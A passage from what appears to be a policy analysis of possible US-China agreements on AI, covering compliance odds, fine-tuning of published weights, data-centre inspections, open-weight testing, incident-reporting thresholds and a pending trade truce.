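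Wide adoption also increases the number of parties that must comply. Suppose each party independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise not to release a dangerous model. The chance that all of them comply is about 90 percent with two parties, 60 percent with ten and 8 percent with fifty. One violation may be enough to defeat the agreement, because nobody can recall published weights. The United States and China could each bind their own developers, but companies in France, Japan or the Gulf would need rules of their own, as would anyone who trains a published model further. Such training takes far fewer chips than building a model from scratch, so counting large data centres would miss it.

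The location of the computing power also matters, because inspectors need the consent of every government that hosts an American company's data centre. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ). This ban would make American computing power easier to count, but it conflicts with the American export programme, whose packages include hardware and cloud services.

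Open-weight models make one part of verification easier, because American testers can examine a published Chinese model without asking permission, and Chinese testers can do the same with an American one. Chinese testers can't do this with the hosted models that American companies keep closed, so the United States learns more from Chinese models than China learns from American ones. The United States could reduce this imbalance, while losing little of its lead, by giving Chinese testers some supervised access to older closed models. But tests of a published model come too late to stop its release, so an agreement would have to require testing before developers publish the weights.

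Wider use could also make incident notices more reliable, since more companies and governments would be watching for intrusions. But it would produce many more incidents. A channel meant for a handful of serious warnings a year would be useless if officials received hundreds of reports a week about faulty shopping agents, so the threshold for reporting matters even more under an adoption-first strategy.

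Supporters of restraint need the hardest agreement in the table, and the easier ones might help them reach it. Officials who have exchanged accurate incident notices for a year have some evidence of each other's honesty, and shared tests could give both sides the same understanding of the danger. However, governments might treat a hotline as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and carry on as before. American and Soviet leaders had their direct line for nine years before they agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and AI companies expect to transform their technology in much less time.

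Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce fails over chips or rare minerals, the incident channel will be more necessary and harder to set up. The two governments could reduce that danger by publishing a threshold, naming the offices that will answer and running the first test before the truce expires. Neither country would have to give up any computing power to do this.
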